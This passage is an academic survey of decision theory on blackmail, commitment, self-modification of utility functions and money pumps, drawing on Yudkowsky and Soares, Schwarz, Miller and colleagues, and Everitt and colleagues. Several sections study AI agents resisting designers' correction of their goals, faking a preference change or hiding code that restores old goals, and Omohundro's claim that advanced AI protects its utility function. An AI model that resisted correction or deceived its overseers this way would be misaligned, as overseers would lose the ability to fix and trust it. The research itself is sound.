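The same target can see the advantage of being a refuser. Before the threatener had formed any view of it, the target would want a device that made payment impossible, because using the device would cause the threatener to expect a refusal. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that causal decision theorists would pay for such a device, but they object to the agent needing one at all, since binding oneself takes foresight and often costs something.

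### Choosing the output of a procedure

Yudkowsky and Soares call their alternative *functional decision theory*. It treats a decision as the output of a mathematical function that takes in an agent's beliefs, goals and observations and returns an act. The same function can operate in more than one place. Two calculators will both give 7336 for 6288 + 1048, although neither affects the other, and nobody who understood them would imagine only one of them giving a different answer. A threatener that predicts the target by modelling how it reasons is like a second calculator, because its prediction and the target's act both depend on what the target's function returns.

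Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation *subjunctive dependence*, and ordinary causation is a special case of it. A causal decision theorist imagines a different act and changes whatever the act would cause, while a functional decision theorist imagines a different output and changes whatever depends on it, including predictions that others have already made.

Let p be the probability that the threatener correctly predicts what the target would do under threat, whether that is paying or refusing. The threatener makes its threat exactly when it predicts payment. A target that follows functional decision theory and has just received the threat reasons like this:

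1. It asks what its procedure should return when the input is "I have received a threat".
2. It imagines that the output is "pay". The threatener would then have predicted payment with probability p and made the threat, and otherwise would have left the target alone. The expected utility is p × (−10) + (1 − p) × 0 = −10p.
3. It imagines that the output is "refuse". The threatener would then have made the threat only by mistake, with probability 1 − p, and the target would have suffered the harm. The expected utility is −100(1 − p).
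4. It does whichever has the higher value.

Refusing is better when 100(1 − p) is less than 10p, which is when p is greater than 10/11, or about 0.91. If the threatener is right 95 per cent of the time, paying is worth −9.5 and refusing −5, so the target refuses. If the threatener is right 80 per cent of the time, paying is worth −8 and refusing −20, so the target pays. A threatener that predicts no better than a coin toss threatens refusers as often as payers, and refusing is then worth −50 on average, compared with −5 for paying.

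The chance of a mistaken threat has to be below one in eleven here, compared with one in ten for acquiring a dislike of giving in. The limit is slightly lower because this threatener can also mistake a payer for a refuser and leave it alone, so payers lose slightly less.

All four steps use the utilities from the original case, and none of these includes a penalty for giving in. The causal and the functional decision theorist agree on what each outcome is worth and that the threat has arrived. They differ over what to imagine changing when they imagine acting differently. Yudkowsky and Soares quote the decision theorist James Joyce, who wrote that rival decision theories are not competing theories of value and disagree only about the standpoint from which to evaluate acts.

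For a demand of D and a harm of H, refusing is the better policy when the threatener's accuracy, p, is greater than H/(H + D). The method therefore doesn't always lead the target to refuse. If a threatener that is right 95 per cent of the time raises the harm from 100 to 1,000 and still asks for 10, refusing is worth −50 and paying −9.5, so the target pays. It would refuse only if the threatener's accuracy were above 99 per cent.

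Yudkowsky and Soares reach the same kind of result for Mechanical Blackmail, where the demand is $1,000 and the damage $1,000,000. They assume that the blackmailer always recognises a payer. If she mistakes a refuser for a payer with probability 0.0009, refusing loses $900 on average and paying loses $1,000, so the victim refuses even with the letter in hand and knowing that the blackmailer has made a mistake. At an error rate of 0.11 per cent (the paper prints 0.011, evidently a slip), refusing loses $1,100 on average, so the victim pays.

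### Dependence and mere correlation

Some things are correlated with a decision without depending on it, and a procedure that ignores the difference can be exploited in another way. An *evidential decision theorist* chooses whichever act would be the best news if she learned she had chosen it. Yudkowsky and Soares test this with a letter about termites. A homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor who knows the truth writes to say that it sent the letter only because either the house has no termites and she will pay the predictor $1,000, or the house has termites and she will not pay.

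Among the people who receive this letter, those who pay have no termites and those who refuse have them. Paying would therefore be good news, so the evidential decision theorist pays the predictor, even though it can't do anything to her house.

The causal decision theorist refuses because paying won't remove any termites. The functional decision theorist also refuses, but they disagree about what would have happened if they had paid. The causal decision theorist says she would have received the same letter and lost $1,000. The functional decision theorist, if she has termites, says the predictor would never have sent the letter. She treats the letter as dependent on her decision, because the predictor based it on her reasoning, but treats the termites as fixed.

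### Choosing a whole policy in advance

Yudkowsky and Soares list Gauthier's 1994 article and Wei Dai's 2009 proposal, *updateless decision theory*, among the forerunners of their theory. An updateless agent chooses its policy using the probabilities it had before it learned anything, whereas most agents revise their probabilities when they learn something and then choose using the revised ones.

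In the blackmail case, the agent compares "pay if threatened", worth −10p, with "refuse if threatened", worth −100(1 − p). When a threat arrives, the agent learns which part of its policy to follow. It still counts the possibilities in which nobody threatened it, and the benefit of refusing comes from those possibilities.

The figures are the same as before, and the two theories agree about this case. Yudkowsky and Soares say that their preferred version of functional decision theory also chooses whole policies. As far as they can tell, choosing a policy rather than a single output makes a difference only in some problems with several agents.

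### The threat has already arrived

Schwarz objects that a person already facing blackmail cannot choose not to be facing it, and he supports this with an extreme case. Suppose you have done something that would ruin you if it came out, and you can keep it secret by paying a blackmailer $1, once. You are certain that you will never be in such a situation again, so refusing would not deter other blackmailers. The blackmailer is extremely reliable at predicting people, but not infallible. Schwarz thinks refusing would be absurd.

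The calculation above shows that a functional decision theorist for whom ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000 refuses to pay the $1 only if the blackmailer's accuracy is above 0.999999. At that accuracy, hardly any refuser would receive the letter. Still, one who does receive it accepts ruin to save a dollar, and Schwarz asks what that person should do.

He also points out something odd in how the theory values refusing. When the threatener is a perfect predictor, refusing is worth 0, and that value comes entirely from the possibility in which there is no threat and so nothing to refuse. We normally evaluate an act by asking what would happen if we did it, but here the agent evaluates refusing by looking only at situations in which it doesn't refuse.

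Defenders reply that we should judge the policy. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to bind oneself to refuse, it is also rational to act predictably as if one had. They add that a correct theory of choice should recommend its own use. Given the chance, a causal decision theorist would change itself to stop using causal decision theory in future dilemmas of this kind. Some causal decision theorists, including Joyce, accept that consequence. Like Parfit, they see nothing wrong with a theory that sometimes advises people to become irrational.

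The argument from binding has a gap. An agent that has locked its wallet in a time safe can no longer choose to pay, but a target that has received the threatening letter still can. Locking the safe is worthwhile because it affects the threatener, and refusing after the letter arrives has no such effect. A defender of the argument has to show that the later decision is connected to the earlier prediction in a way that matters to choice.

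Yudkowsky and Soares use the comparison with calculators to argue that a causal decision theorist who imagines acting differently while the prediction stays the same is like someone who imagines one calculator changing its answer while the other does not. They also reject the complaint that their agent believes it controls the past. A causal decision theorist considers several acts even though, in a deterministic world, an agent can perform only one. They argue that if this is legitimate, so is imagining different outputs of the agent's decision procedure. Schwarz denies that causal decision theorists imagine anything impossible. When he considers what would happen if he paid, he imagines that his procedure tells him to pay and that the threatener, who can make mistakes, predicted wrongly.

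In 2020, a reader of Schwarz's blog passed on another defence, which came from a contributor to the forum LessWrong. According to this defence, the person deciding whether to pay might be the real target or might exist only in the hypothetical case that the threatener considered before acting, and the decision settles which. Schwarz replied that he is certain he is real and that nothing he could do would make him hypothetical.

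### What it means to do better

Yudkowsky and Soares defend their theory mainly by arguing that agents that follow it get more of what they want. One example has 1,000 targets that pay and 1,000 that refuse, each facing a threatener that is right 95 per cent of the time.

| | Payers | Refusers |
|---|---|---|
| Threats received | 950 | 50 |
| Loss from each threat | 10 | 100 |
| Total loss | 9,500 | 5,000 |

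The refusers lose less in total. But among targets that have received a threat, each refuser loses ten times as much as each payer.

Schwarz prefers the second comparison. In a 2019 comment, he granted that selfish functional decision theorists often do better on average across a population. But he thought a more adequate test was which theory gives better results over a wide range of decision problems, however the agents came to face them. Causal decision theorists generally do better on that test, though he added that he could not prove it was the right one. Yudkowsky and Soares ask whether anyone would want to hide textbooks of the correct theory from a beloved daughter, in case she came to believe them and did worse. They limit their own claim to what they call fair problems, in which the outcome depends only on what the agent does in the problem at hand.

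Both sides can accept the totals, so the totals can't settle the disagreement. A causal decision theorist can use the bottom row to decide what kind of agent to build or become, and the middle row to decide how to respond to a threat that has arrived. Anyone who also uses the bottom row to choose the response is assuming that acts should be judged as parts of policies.

Schwarz also describes a case where functional decision theorists do worse over their whole lives than causal decision theorists. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he would rather exist miserably than not exist. He has reason to think that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory recommended having no children, his father would probably have had none, and the man would not exist. So if he follows the theory, he has children and is miserable, while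 a causal decision theorist in his place has none and is happier.

One reader objected that the story fails if every ancestor reasoned the same way, since somebody at the beginning must have had children for another reason. Schwarz replied that his cases don't assume that everyone's choices are certain to match. The case is awkward for defenders because it resembles blackmail. In both, the agent treats something already settled, the man's existence or the threat's arrival, as depending on the present decision. Someone who is happy to refuse the blackmailer has to accept having the children too, or explain how the father's choice differs from the blackmailer's prediction.

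The supposition itself raises a more technical problem. What a function returns for a given input is a mathematical fact, so supposing that it returns something else means supposing something mathematically false. Mathematicians do this when they suppose that there is a largest prime number, but they do it to derive a contradiction, from which anything follows. If supposing that the procedure returns "pay" worked that way, the target could conclude both that it would be rich and that it would be ruined. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that there is no satisfactory account of such suppositions and no general method for finding out what depends on a procedure's output. They regard this as perhaps the largest open problem for their theory, but as a technical one, since people already reason sensibly about mathematical claims that may turn out to be false.

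The blackmail case doesn't need any of this. Schwarz suggests that the agent could simply suppose "I am the kind of agent who pays", which is an ordinary supposition that might be true or false. This gives the same figures as before, −10p for paying and −100(1 − p) for refusing. The remaining dispute is whether a target that has already received the threat should use those figures.

### A theory of commitment

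Perhaps the two sides are answering different questions. The essay *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* observes that nearly everyone thinks an agent should turn itself into a refuser in advance if it can. Its author has so proposed a more modest reading of functional and updateless decision theory, called "commitment theory". On this reading, causal decision theory can still be the theory of which act is best, and the other two don't compete with it because they are about what an agent should commit itself to.

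The agent makes one general resolution, to do whatever it would have been good to commit to in advance. When a threat arrives, it refuses because it has resolved to. Causal reasoning supports making the resolution because it will influence what later threateners predict. With an accuracy of 0.95, the resolution raises the agent's expected utility from −9.5 to −5, so it is worth making if doing so lowers utility by less than 4.5. The agent compares −10p with −100(1 − p) to decide which resolution to make, whereas if it had made none, it would compare −10 with −100 to find the best act.

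This reading gives up the claim that refusing is rational once the threat has come. Someone who holds it can agree with Parfit that making the resolution was rational but keeping it is not, and with MacIntosh that the target is acting against its own preferences. The proposal requires only that agents can make resolutions that hold. Defenders of resolute choice, the practice of sticking to a plan after it has become unattractive, have to assume this too.

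But the commitment reading doesn't reproduce everything that functional decision theorists recommend. Suppose a threatener studies the target on Monday and predicts how it will respond, the target considers on Tuesday whether to resolve to refuse threats, and the threat arrives on Wednesday. If the target follows causal decision theory, its resolution can influence only later predictions. It has reason to resolve to refuse threateners who study it from Tuesday on, but not this one. An agent that has followed functional decision theory all along refuses this threat too, if Monday's prediction was accurate enough.

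The essay's examples are a person who faces blackmail without ever having thought about how to respond, and an AI system that is threatened immediately after its creation. Neither has had the chance to commit to anything. Functional decision theorists say that both should refuse. The essay argues that the greater success of refusers cannot justify this, because it is too late for either to become a refuser before the threat.

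The author sees three ways to justify changing the method. Other branches of reality might exist, in which the target's decision to refuse keeps threateners away. Or there might be only one reality, and the target's refusal makes it true that the threat never happened. Or the target might be the abstract computation that produces its decision, and that computation helps determine whether any threat occurs in the physical world. All three are claims about what exists. The author thinks something close to them is true, but that defenders should openly say they rely on it.

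Yudkowsky and Soares think they can avoid the issue. They say that one can follow their theory without accepting any particular view of free will or possible worlds, and that it makes no difference whether the agent ever had a chance to commit, because it acts as it would have committed itself to act. But this describes only what the agent does, so a target that never made a commitment can still ask why it should act as if it had.

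Other defenders accept that their position depends on the metaphysics. In a comment on the essay, Dai recalled that the original statement of updateless decision theory explicitly described the agent as a program that cared about what happened in other programs, and assumed by default that all mathematical structures might exist. Dai thought academic philosophers might have taken more interest if the work had been presented less as an improved theory and more as evidence that decision theory is more puzzling than anyone had realised. The essay also quotes Soares as agreeing that a critic may fairly object that his position is metaphysically wrong. Scott Garrabrant, another researcher quoted in the essay, traces the disagreement to what people take themselves to be. Someone who thinks "I am a physical object" sees the letter as something to deal with now and the past as fixed, while someone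 who thinks "I am an algorithm" believes they were already part of the threatener's prediction.

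## When a changed method is enough and when the preferences must change

A target that strongly dislikes giving in does well because it refuses threats, but a target without that dislike could refuse them too. If behaving like a proud agent would serve the target's present preferences, why shouldn't it behave that way and keep those preferences?

Miller and colleagues raise this puzzle about their own proposal. They give three conditions that they think cover most cases in which an artificial general intelligence would want to change its utility function:

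1. It expects to do better, by its old utility function, if it makes the change.
2. It cares how other agents will treat it.
3. Others can observe its utility function, at least in part.

They think the first condition is probably necessary and sufficient, but that it will usually hold only if the other two do. A machine that quickly became the most powerful agent in existence would have little reason to care how others treated it, so it would probably keep its utility function.

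The first condition looks contradictory. Let U be the old utility function and U′ the new one, and let π and π′ be the best behaviour under each. The change is worthwhile only if π′ does better than π under U, but π is by definition the best behaviour under U.

Miller and colleagues answer that the best behaviour may include changing U. Suppose a villain holds a gun to the agent's head and has a scanner that shows him the agent's utility function. He will shoot the agent and destroy everything it values unless it adopts U′. Acting as if it had adopted U′ would not help, because the scanner would show that it still had U.

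### Why a policy chooser usually gains nothing

Most threateners have no such scanner, and a short proof shows when an agent can do without the change. Let V(π) be the expected utility, by the old utility function, of having policy π, counting how others respond to it. The proof needs two assumptions:

- Others respond only to the agent's policy, that is, to what it would do in each situation.
- Any policy that the agent would follow after changing its utility function is also open to it without the change.

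Suppose the agent changes its utility function and then follows policy π′. By the old function, the result is worth V(π′). The agent could have followed π′ without the change, and others would have responded in the same way, so the result would again have been worth V(π′). The best policy open to the unchanged agent is worth at least that much:

max V(π) ≥ V(π′)

In the blackmail case, if the threatener predicts targets with accuracy p, an agent that refuses gets −100(1 − p) on average, whether it refuses from pride or because of a policy. Changing the agent's preferences therefore gains nothing, and if the change has any drawback, the agent does better without it.

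In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) prove a related theorem. At each step, their agent acts on the world and chooses its policy or utility function for the next step. Whether it modifies itself harmfully depends on how it values the future.

A "hedonistic" agent judges each future by the utility function it will have then, so it does best to install one that gives every outcome the top score. Such a chess program might find a bug that lets it set its own utility to 1 permanently, and then stop caring about winning. An "ignorant" agent judges by its present function but doesn't foresee that modifying itself will change what it does later, so it is indifferent to modifying itself and may do itself damage. A "realistic" agent also judges by its present function, but it foresees this change. Everitt and colleagues prove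 that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, any modification it makes will leave it acting just as well by its original function.

For a realistic agent, changing the utility function is only an indirect way of changing the policy. Conversely, any policy is optimal under a utility function that assigns maximum utility whenever the latest act is the one the policy prescribes.

The theorem assumes that what the agent observes next doesn't depend on how it has modified itself. Everitt and colleagues say this assumption is mainly technical and is reasonable if the agent's internals are secure. But it rules out cases where someone looks inside the agent and responds to what they find. It even rules out a threatener that predicts the target's policy, because the world in their model responds only to what the agent has actually done. The short proof above allows for predictions of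 the agent's policy, but not for responses to the preferences behind that policy.

### Agents that can only choose act by act

The second assumption fails for an agent that chooses each act separately. Such an agent can follow a policy only if every act it requires will seem best to the agent when the time comes, so it can follow a policy of refusing only if it dislikes giving in strongly enough.

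Miller and colleagues give an example in which a machine promises to reward Alice if she is nice to it. The machine would rather have her be nice and get the reward than be mean and get nothing. But once she has been nice, handing over the reward would only leave the machine worse off, so Alice expects it to break its promise and is mean. A threat to punish her fails for the same reason, since carrying it out would use up resources and gain nothing. The machine could solve both problems by visibly giving itself a strong dislike of breaking its word. A policy chooser wouldn't need this dislike if Alice could predict its policy.

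A machine that deals with many people might keep its word to protect its reputation. But Miller and colleagues point out that reputation is less effective when a machine can change its utility function. A machine that had publicly broken a promise could regain trust by modifying itself, so it would have less to lose by breaking its word, and Alice would know this. Declining to modify itself would also look suspicious. They compare the modification to a spell that forces you to tell the truth, which you could cast before a first date or a criminal trial. If everyone knew you could cast it, they would trust you less if you didn't.

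An agent can have the same trouble with itself. *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (2019) considers a machine whose preferences change over time, so that its later selves are in some sense other agents. The machine might change its utility function now to align their preferences with its present ones.

An act-by-act chooser could protect itself without changing its preferences, by locking its money in a time safe or handing the decision to someone else. It needs the new preference only if these measures are unavailable, more burdensome, or harder for a threatener to see. MacIntosh holds that a rational agent always acts on the preferences it has at the time. If he is right, the proof is valid but no rational agent meets its second assumption.

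### Adding a taste for revenge

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro had already noticed that an agent might want to change its utility function to deter others. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), he argued that almost all advanced AI systems will protect their utility functions from modification, with some exceptions that arise because a system stores its utility function in a physical form.

As Omohundro explained in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), one exception is a system whose utility function is about its own stored utility function, and another is a system that needs to save memory. He found a third, which he credited to Carl Shulman, more interesting. In a conflict, a system might add a term to its utility function that values retribution against anyone who has harmed it, even if retaliating leaves it worse off, and then reveal this to its opponent. Omohundro recognised that getting the opponent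 to believe what it sees is a further difficulty.

Unlike a dislike of giving in, a desire for revenge can protect even a target that would pay. Suppose that once the blackmail is over, the target can spend 3 to make the threatener lose 20. With its original preferences it wouldn't, but it will if it values retribution at more than 3. A threatener that is paid then ends up with 10 − 20 = −10, and one that is refused ends up with −5 − 20 = −25. It does better to leave the target alone, even if it is certain that the target would pay. This protection requires that the target can still strike back afterwards.

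An agent that chooses policies could get the same protection by adopting a policy of striking back, if its opponent could predict that policy. Omohundro's exception therefore matters mainly for agents that choose one act at a time, and for agents whose preferences an opponent can see more clearly than their future actions.

### Adversaries that look at preferences

Suppose a threatener has a scanner that shows it the target's utilities but not how the target chooses, and it threatens everyone who ranks paying above suffering the harm. A refuser by method still values paying at −10 and the harm at −100, so the threatener can't tell it from a payer. It will be threatened whatever its policy is, so it does best to pay and lose 10. A refuser by preference loses nothing, because the scanner shows that it would rather suffer the harm, so it isn't threatened. Here the changed preference saves 10,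 which no policy that leaves the utilities unchanged can do.

This threatener, though, wants money and uses preferences only to predict who will pay. It loses 5 whenever a target with ordinary preferences refuses anyway. If more than two thirds of these targets refused, it would do better to stop threatening them or to find out how each one chooses. But a single target that meets it only once has no reason to lose an extra 90 to teach it this.

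The villain is different because he wants the agent to have U′, so information about its behaviour won't satisfy him. His demand that the agent change U is also a threat in its own right. If he makes the threat only because he expects the agent to comply, an agent that chooses by policy may do better to refuse, as in the blackmail case. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of decision theory probably matters for blackmail, but leave that question aside.

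A clearer example would be someone who makes no demand but treats agents better if they have certain preferences. A person choosing a friend may want someone who really cares about them, and may not be content with someone who would always act as if they cared.

An enemy may also care about an agent's preferences because it wants to harm the agent. Miller and colleagues imagine a machine that wants as many paperclips as possible and expects to meet hostile agents. It visibly changes its utility function so that green paperclips are terrible for it. The hostile agents then make green paperclips to hurt it, which increases the number of paperclips, as it originally wanted. This is close to a surrogate goal, a goal added to draw threats away from what the agent first cared about. Merely acting hurt would not fool an enemy that could read the machine's utility function.

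### Fair problems

Yudkowsky and Soares limit their claims for functional decision theory to *fair problems*, meaning those in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in that problem.

Yudkowsky and Soares introduce the idea of a fair problem to answer causal decision theorists who complain that Newcomb's Problem punishes rational people. They reply that the predictor cares only whether someone will leave the extra thousand behind, not why. They would agree that she was being unfair if she scanned people's brains and punished those who followed causal decision theory. It would also be unfair to reward people in one problem for what they would do in another. No theory can do best in every unfair problem, because for any theory we can imagine someone who punishes its followers.

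By this standard, the ordinary blackmail case is fair, since the threatener cares only whether the target will pay. The case of the threatener with the scanner is unfair, because that threatener treats two targets differently even if both would refuse. A proud causal decision theorist can do better against it than a functional decision theorist with ordinary preferences, and this doesn't contradict anything Yudkowsky and Soares claim. But people often choose whom to trust, or whom to bully, by what they think the other person cares about, so unfair problems of this kind aren't rare.

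The boundary is harder to draw if agents can change their preferences at will. Changing them is then a behaviour, so an adversary that responds to preferences is also responding to behaviour. A functional decision theorist who knew the scanner was coming could include the change in her policy and become proud beforehand. If an agent can't change its preferences, the same scanner punishes it for something it can't help.

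Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no formal definition of a fair decision problem. Suppose someone has a copy of a particular functional decision theorist and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. The outcome depends only on behaviour, yet that theorist always loses while others can win. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest comparing her result with that of a causal decision theorist who is punished for acting as a copy of himself does, but they don't know how to make this kind of substitution in general.

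### When preferences are easier to show than a rule

A threatener that cares only about behaviour may still find preferences easier to check. Suppose the threatener gains 10 if the target pays and loses 5 if it doesn't. Seeing the target's pride would lower its estimate of the chance of payment to 0.1, while hearing about the target's rule against paying would lower it only to 0.5. A threat is then worth 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 5 = −3.5 to the threatener if it sees the pride, and 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 if it hears about the rule. Only the pride deters the threatener, though the rule would have worked as well if the target could have proved it had one.

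Emotions may help people show what they want. The economist Robert Frank argued in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function* (1987) that blushing when you lie is embarrassing at the time, but being known as a blusher is a great advantage in situations that require trust. In his model, people develop tastes that help them commit to acts that will later seem unattractive. Visible anger at a threat could help a target in the same way, whereas a calm decision to follow a policy may leave no outward sign.

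Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007), in *Evolution of Preferences*, examine whether it matters that others can see what someone wants. In their model, players are randomly paired to play a game. Each acts on their own preferences, but a separate set of payoffs determines who prospers. A stable outcome must be efficient if players can see each other's preferences, but if they can't, it must be a *Nash equilibrium*, where neither player could get a higher payoff by changing only their own action. This supports the third condition, that others must be able to observe the change. But the players differ only in their preferences, so the result can't show whether a visible change of method would work as well.

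Miller and colleagues suggest that a group of machines could submit their code to a program that reveals only their utility functions. This would help a machine that refuses exploitation because of its preferences, but not one that refuses because of how it chooses, since its utility function is the same as that of a machine that gives in. A program that certified decision procedures would help the second kind of refuser, so what a community chooses to certify affects which kind can protect itself.

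Even if an observer can inspect the target perfectly, a preference may be more convincing than a rule. An observer who sees the target's pride only has to believe that the target will do what it most wants. One who sees a rule must also believe that the target will follow it when paying looks better, which MacIntosh doubts.

But both can be faked. An agent would do even better by its old utility function if it could deceive others into thinking it had changed. Or it might really change but hide a computer virus near its code that would later restore the old function. Miller and colleagues expect others to look for evidence that is hard to fake. The changed agent would also search for any such virus, since it would no longer want to change back. These precautions use resources, and any remaining suspicion makes the change less useful.

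### The cost of a lasting change

An agent that changes its utility function will normally protect the new one, for the same reasons it had to protect the old one. Everitt and colleagues observe that if designers give a realistic agent the wrong utility function and later try to correct it, the agent will resist. An agent that changes its own preferences is in the same position as those designers, because if it chooses the wrong ones, its later self will normally resist correction.

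Suppose threateners predict a target's choices with an accuracy of 0.95, which makes refusing the better policy by the target's original preferences, and the target acquires an unconditional dislike of giving in. Later the accuracy falls to 0.8, which makes paying better by those preferences. A policy chooser that learns of this starts paying. The target that dislikes giving in keeps refusing and sees nothing to repair, although its original preferences now favour paying. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a functional decision theorist wouldn't want to change her method either, even with the blackmail letter in her hand. But her method lets her respond to the new accuracy, because she never came to value refusing for its own sake.

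Further changes to an agent's preferences can turn it against its original aim. Miller and colleagues imagine one machine that wants only paperclips and another that wants only thumbtacks. To gain each other's trust, both adopt a utility function that weights paperclips and thumbtacks equally. They then meet a powerful third machine that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips, and threatens war unless they adopt its preferences.

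Suppose war would leave the machines with 40 paperclips and 40 thumbtacks, while agreeing would produce 100 thumbtacks and no paperclips. By their shared function, war is worth 40 and agreement 50, so they agree. The first machine originally wanted only paperclips, but now it wants to get rid of them. It made both changes willingly, and each looked like an improvement by the function it had at the time.

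Miller and colleagues propose that when the machine first changes its utility function, it should also give itself an enormous dislike of any later change that would be worse by the original function. This safeguard would have stopped the machine from turning against paperclips. But it only blocks changes and doesn't bring any about. In the example with falling accuracy, removing the target's pride would be better by its old preferences, but the target still wouldn't want to remove it. Miller and colleagues also note that a thumbtack maximiser will be wary of an ally whose fondness for thumbtacks could easily be erased by the next change.

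Competition could make the loss much larger. Miller and colleagues describe a world in which many machines fight over scarce resources and any that falls slightly behind its peers dies. If giving more weight to influencing others provides an advantage, a machine and its rivals must all do so. The survivors might eventually keep only a small part of their original goals. They could agree to limit these changes, but each would be tempted to cheat. The pressure to change preferences depends on others rewarding the preferences themselves. The proof shows that if others rewarded only policies, a machine could match its rivals' behaviour and keep its original goals.

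Perhaps a designer could keep the new preference open to correction. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes how to build goals that accept updates, so that an agent has no incentive to preserve its current goal. A target built this way could refuse threats until its owner sent an update removing its pride. But once a threat arrives, an owner who still values paying at −10 and the harm at −100 has a reason to send that update immediately. A threatener that foresees this will make the threat, unless the owner would also reliably refuse.

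## Exploitation without threats: money pumps and resolute choice

Someone who makes threats has to be ready to do harm, but some agents lose money to people who only offer them trades. Suppose a stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C and C to A. If each swap costs the collector one unit of money, a dealer can trade the collector from A to C, then to B, then back to A. The collector wanted each trade but now has the same stamp and three fewer units of money, and the dealer can start over. Decision theorists call such an agent a *money pump*.

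Ordinary considerations can produce such a cycle. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, retells an example from the 1950s about a man choosing between a full professorship at $5,000, an associate professorship at $5,500 and an assistant professorship at $6,000. He goes by prestige when the salaries are close and by salary when they are not, so he prefers full to associate, associate to assistant, and assistant to full. The dean charges him $20 for each change of contract, and after three changes he is back to his first offer and $60 poorer. A committee that votes by majority can also have cyclic preferences, even if none of its members does.

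In the blackmail case, the target's utilities of 0, −10 and −100 are consistent, and the threatener profits from the way the target pursues them. In the money pump, the fault is in the victim's preferences. No utility function can represent them, because u(A) would have to be higher than u(B), u(B) higher than u(C), and u(C) higher than u(A).

### Repairing the preferences

The obvious remedy is to give up one of the three preferences. If the agent stops preferring C to A, it ranks A first, B second and C third, and the dealer can't get it to trade A away.

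This changes what the agent wants, as acquiring pride does, but it is harder to justify by the agent's old preferences. The blackmail target would get 0 with pride instead of −10, measured by the utility function it already has. An agent with cyclic preferences has no such function, and each possible repair gives up something it now prefers. MacIntosh, who thinks agents should judge new preferences by their present ones, doesn't try to advise such an agent. He says that someone whose values are so badly ordered that they recommend both keeping and revising a preference is irrational on any account.

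### Looking ahead

An agent might keep its cyclic preferences but think further ahead. If it knows that the dealer will make exactly three offers, it can predict its last choice first and work back from there, a method called *backward induction*.

At the third offer, the agent would swap B for A. Accepting the second offer would therefore leave it with A after paying 3 in all, while refusing would leave it with C after paying only 1. It prefers C to A, so it would refuse. Accepting the first offer therefore gets it C for 1, which it prefers to keeping A. Only its method of choosing has changed, and it now makes one trade, paying 1 for something it wanted, and stops.

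But a dealer can adapt. In *Money Pump with Foresight*, the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz describes one who persists, repeating any offer the agent refuses. The agent can no longer count on stopping at C, because it knows it would accept B when the dealer offered it again. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, improved on this. With a price of 1, their dealer tells an agent holding A that he will make these offers in turn, stopping as soon as it accepts one:

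1. Pay 1 and keep A.
2. Swap A for B, free of charge.
3. Swap A for C, free of charge.

The agent would accept the third offer because it prefers C to A. If it refused the second offer, it would therefore end up with C, so it would accept and get B, which it prefers. This means that refusing the first offer would leave it with B, and it would rather have A and be 1 poorer. So it accepts the first offer and pays 1, although it could have kept A for nothing by refusing all three.

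Gustafsson shows that the argument needs the agent to trust itself to choose well only as long as it has made no mistake. This answers a sceptic who doubts that an agent that has mistakenly refused the first offer should still trust its later choices. Suppose the agent could refuse the first two offers without a mistake. It would then still trust itself at the third and take C, which makes refusing B a mistake after all. So at least one of those refusals is irrational. Now suppose that refusing the first offer is not irrational. The agent then still trusts itself at the second offer, where refusing B must be the irrational move, so it takes B. But then refusing the first offer got it B when it could have had A for 1, so that refusal was a mistake too.

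The agent is paying for protection from its own later choices. If it could rely on itself to turn down C, it would keep A and its money.

### Keeping to a plan

The philosopher Edward McClennen recommended *resolute choice*, which means adopting a plan and keeping to it even when one would have chosen differently without it. A resolute agent plans to refuse all three offers, refuses them, and keeps A without paying anything. At the third offer, though, it could have C for free, and it seems to prefer C to A. Gustafsson finds six accounts in the literature of how a resolute agent sticks to its plan, and he rejects them all as answers to the money pump.

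On the account Gustafsson takes from Gauthier, only the agent's method of choosing has changed. The agent still prefers C to A but keeps A because it planned to. Gustafsson considers this irrational because the agent's preferences over final outcomes should already cover everything it cares about, so it has no reason left to reject C. MacIntosh had earlier made the same objection to McClennen, arguing that a resolution cannot make it rational to choose an option one prefers less.

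A defender can point out that without the plan, the agent would have paid 1, which is worse than keeping A. Gustafsson replies that this was a reason for adopting the plan. By the third offer, the alternative to keeping A is C rather than paying 1.

This reply resembles the case for paying a blackmailer once the threat has arrived, but the resolute agent can answer it better than the blackmail target can. Keeping A leaves the agent better off than if it had made no plan, so it passes Gauthier's 1994 test, which the blackmail target fails by refusing to pay and suffering a harm of 100. Unlike a resolve to refuse threats, the plan also works without anyone else knowing about it, as long as the agent can predict its own choices.

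Gustafsson finds three of the other accounts in McClennen's writings, and all of them change what the agent wants. In one, adopting the plan makes the agent prefer A to everything the dealer offers. Gustafsson replies that an agent that has to give up its cyclic preferences to escape exploitation has conceded that they were a fault. He adds that revising one's preferences is an extra option at the start, which may have a price. If the revision costs the agent 2, it does better to pay the dealer 1.

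McClennen also suggested that the agent keeps its ordinary preferences but has a higher-order preference for being steadfast. Gustafsson thinks that if such a preference guides choice, it belongs among the agent's overall preferences. That leads to McClennen's remaining suggestion, that the agent cares about how it got something as well as what it has. "A, having kept to my plan" is then a different outcome from plain A, and the agent may prefer it to "C, having broken my plan".

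Gustafsson accepts that this agent would escape but denies that its preference is rational. He argues that any reasons it had for the plan no longer apply by the third offer, and he sees no sense in caring about a plan for its own sake. He says the same of an agent that hates being pumped. If he is right, a terminal dislike of giving in to threats looks suspect too, because it also makes the agent care about something besides what it will have afterwards. MacIntosh is more permissive. He thinks a terminal preference is reasonable unless having a different one would serve it better, and a preference for steadfastness could easily meet that standard.

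On another account, making a plan leaves the agent unable to accept the later offers. This changes its options but not its preferences or its way of choosing. Gustafsson objects that people can usually still break their plans. Odysseus had himself tied to the mast because merely planning to sail past the Sirens would not have kept him on course, and being tied up was an additional option that not every sailor has.

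In the sixth, more modest account, the agent keeps to its plan unless it prefers to depart from it. This doesn't help an agent with cyclic preferences, which does prefer C at the third offer, but it may be enough for an agent whose preferences have gaps.

### When the agent cannot rank its options

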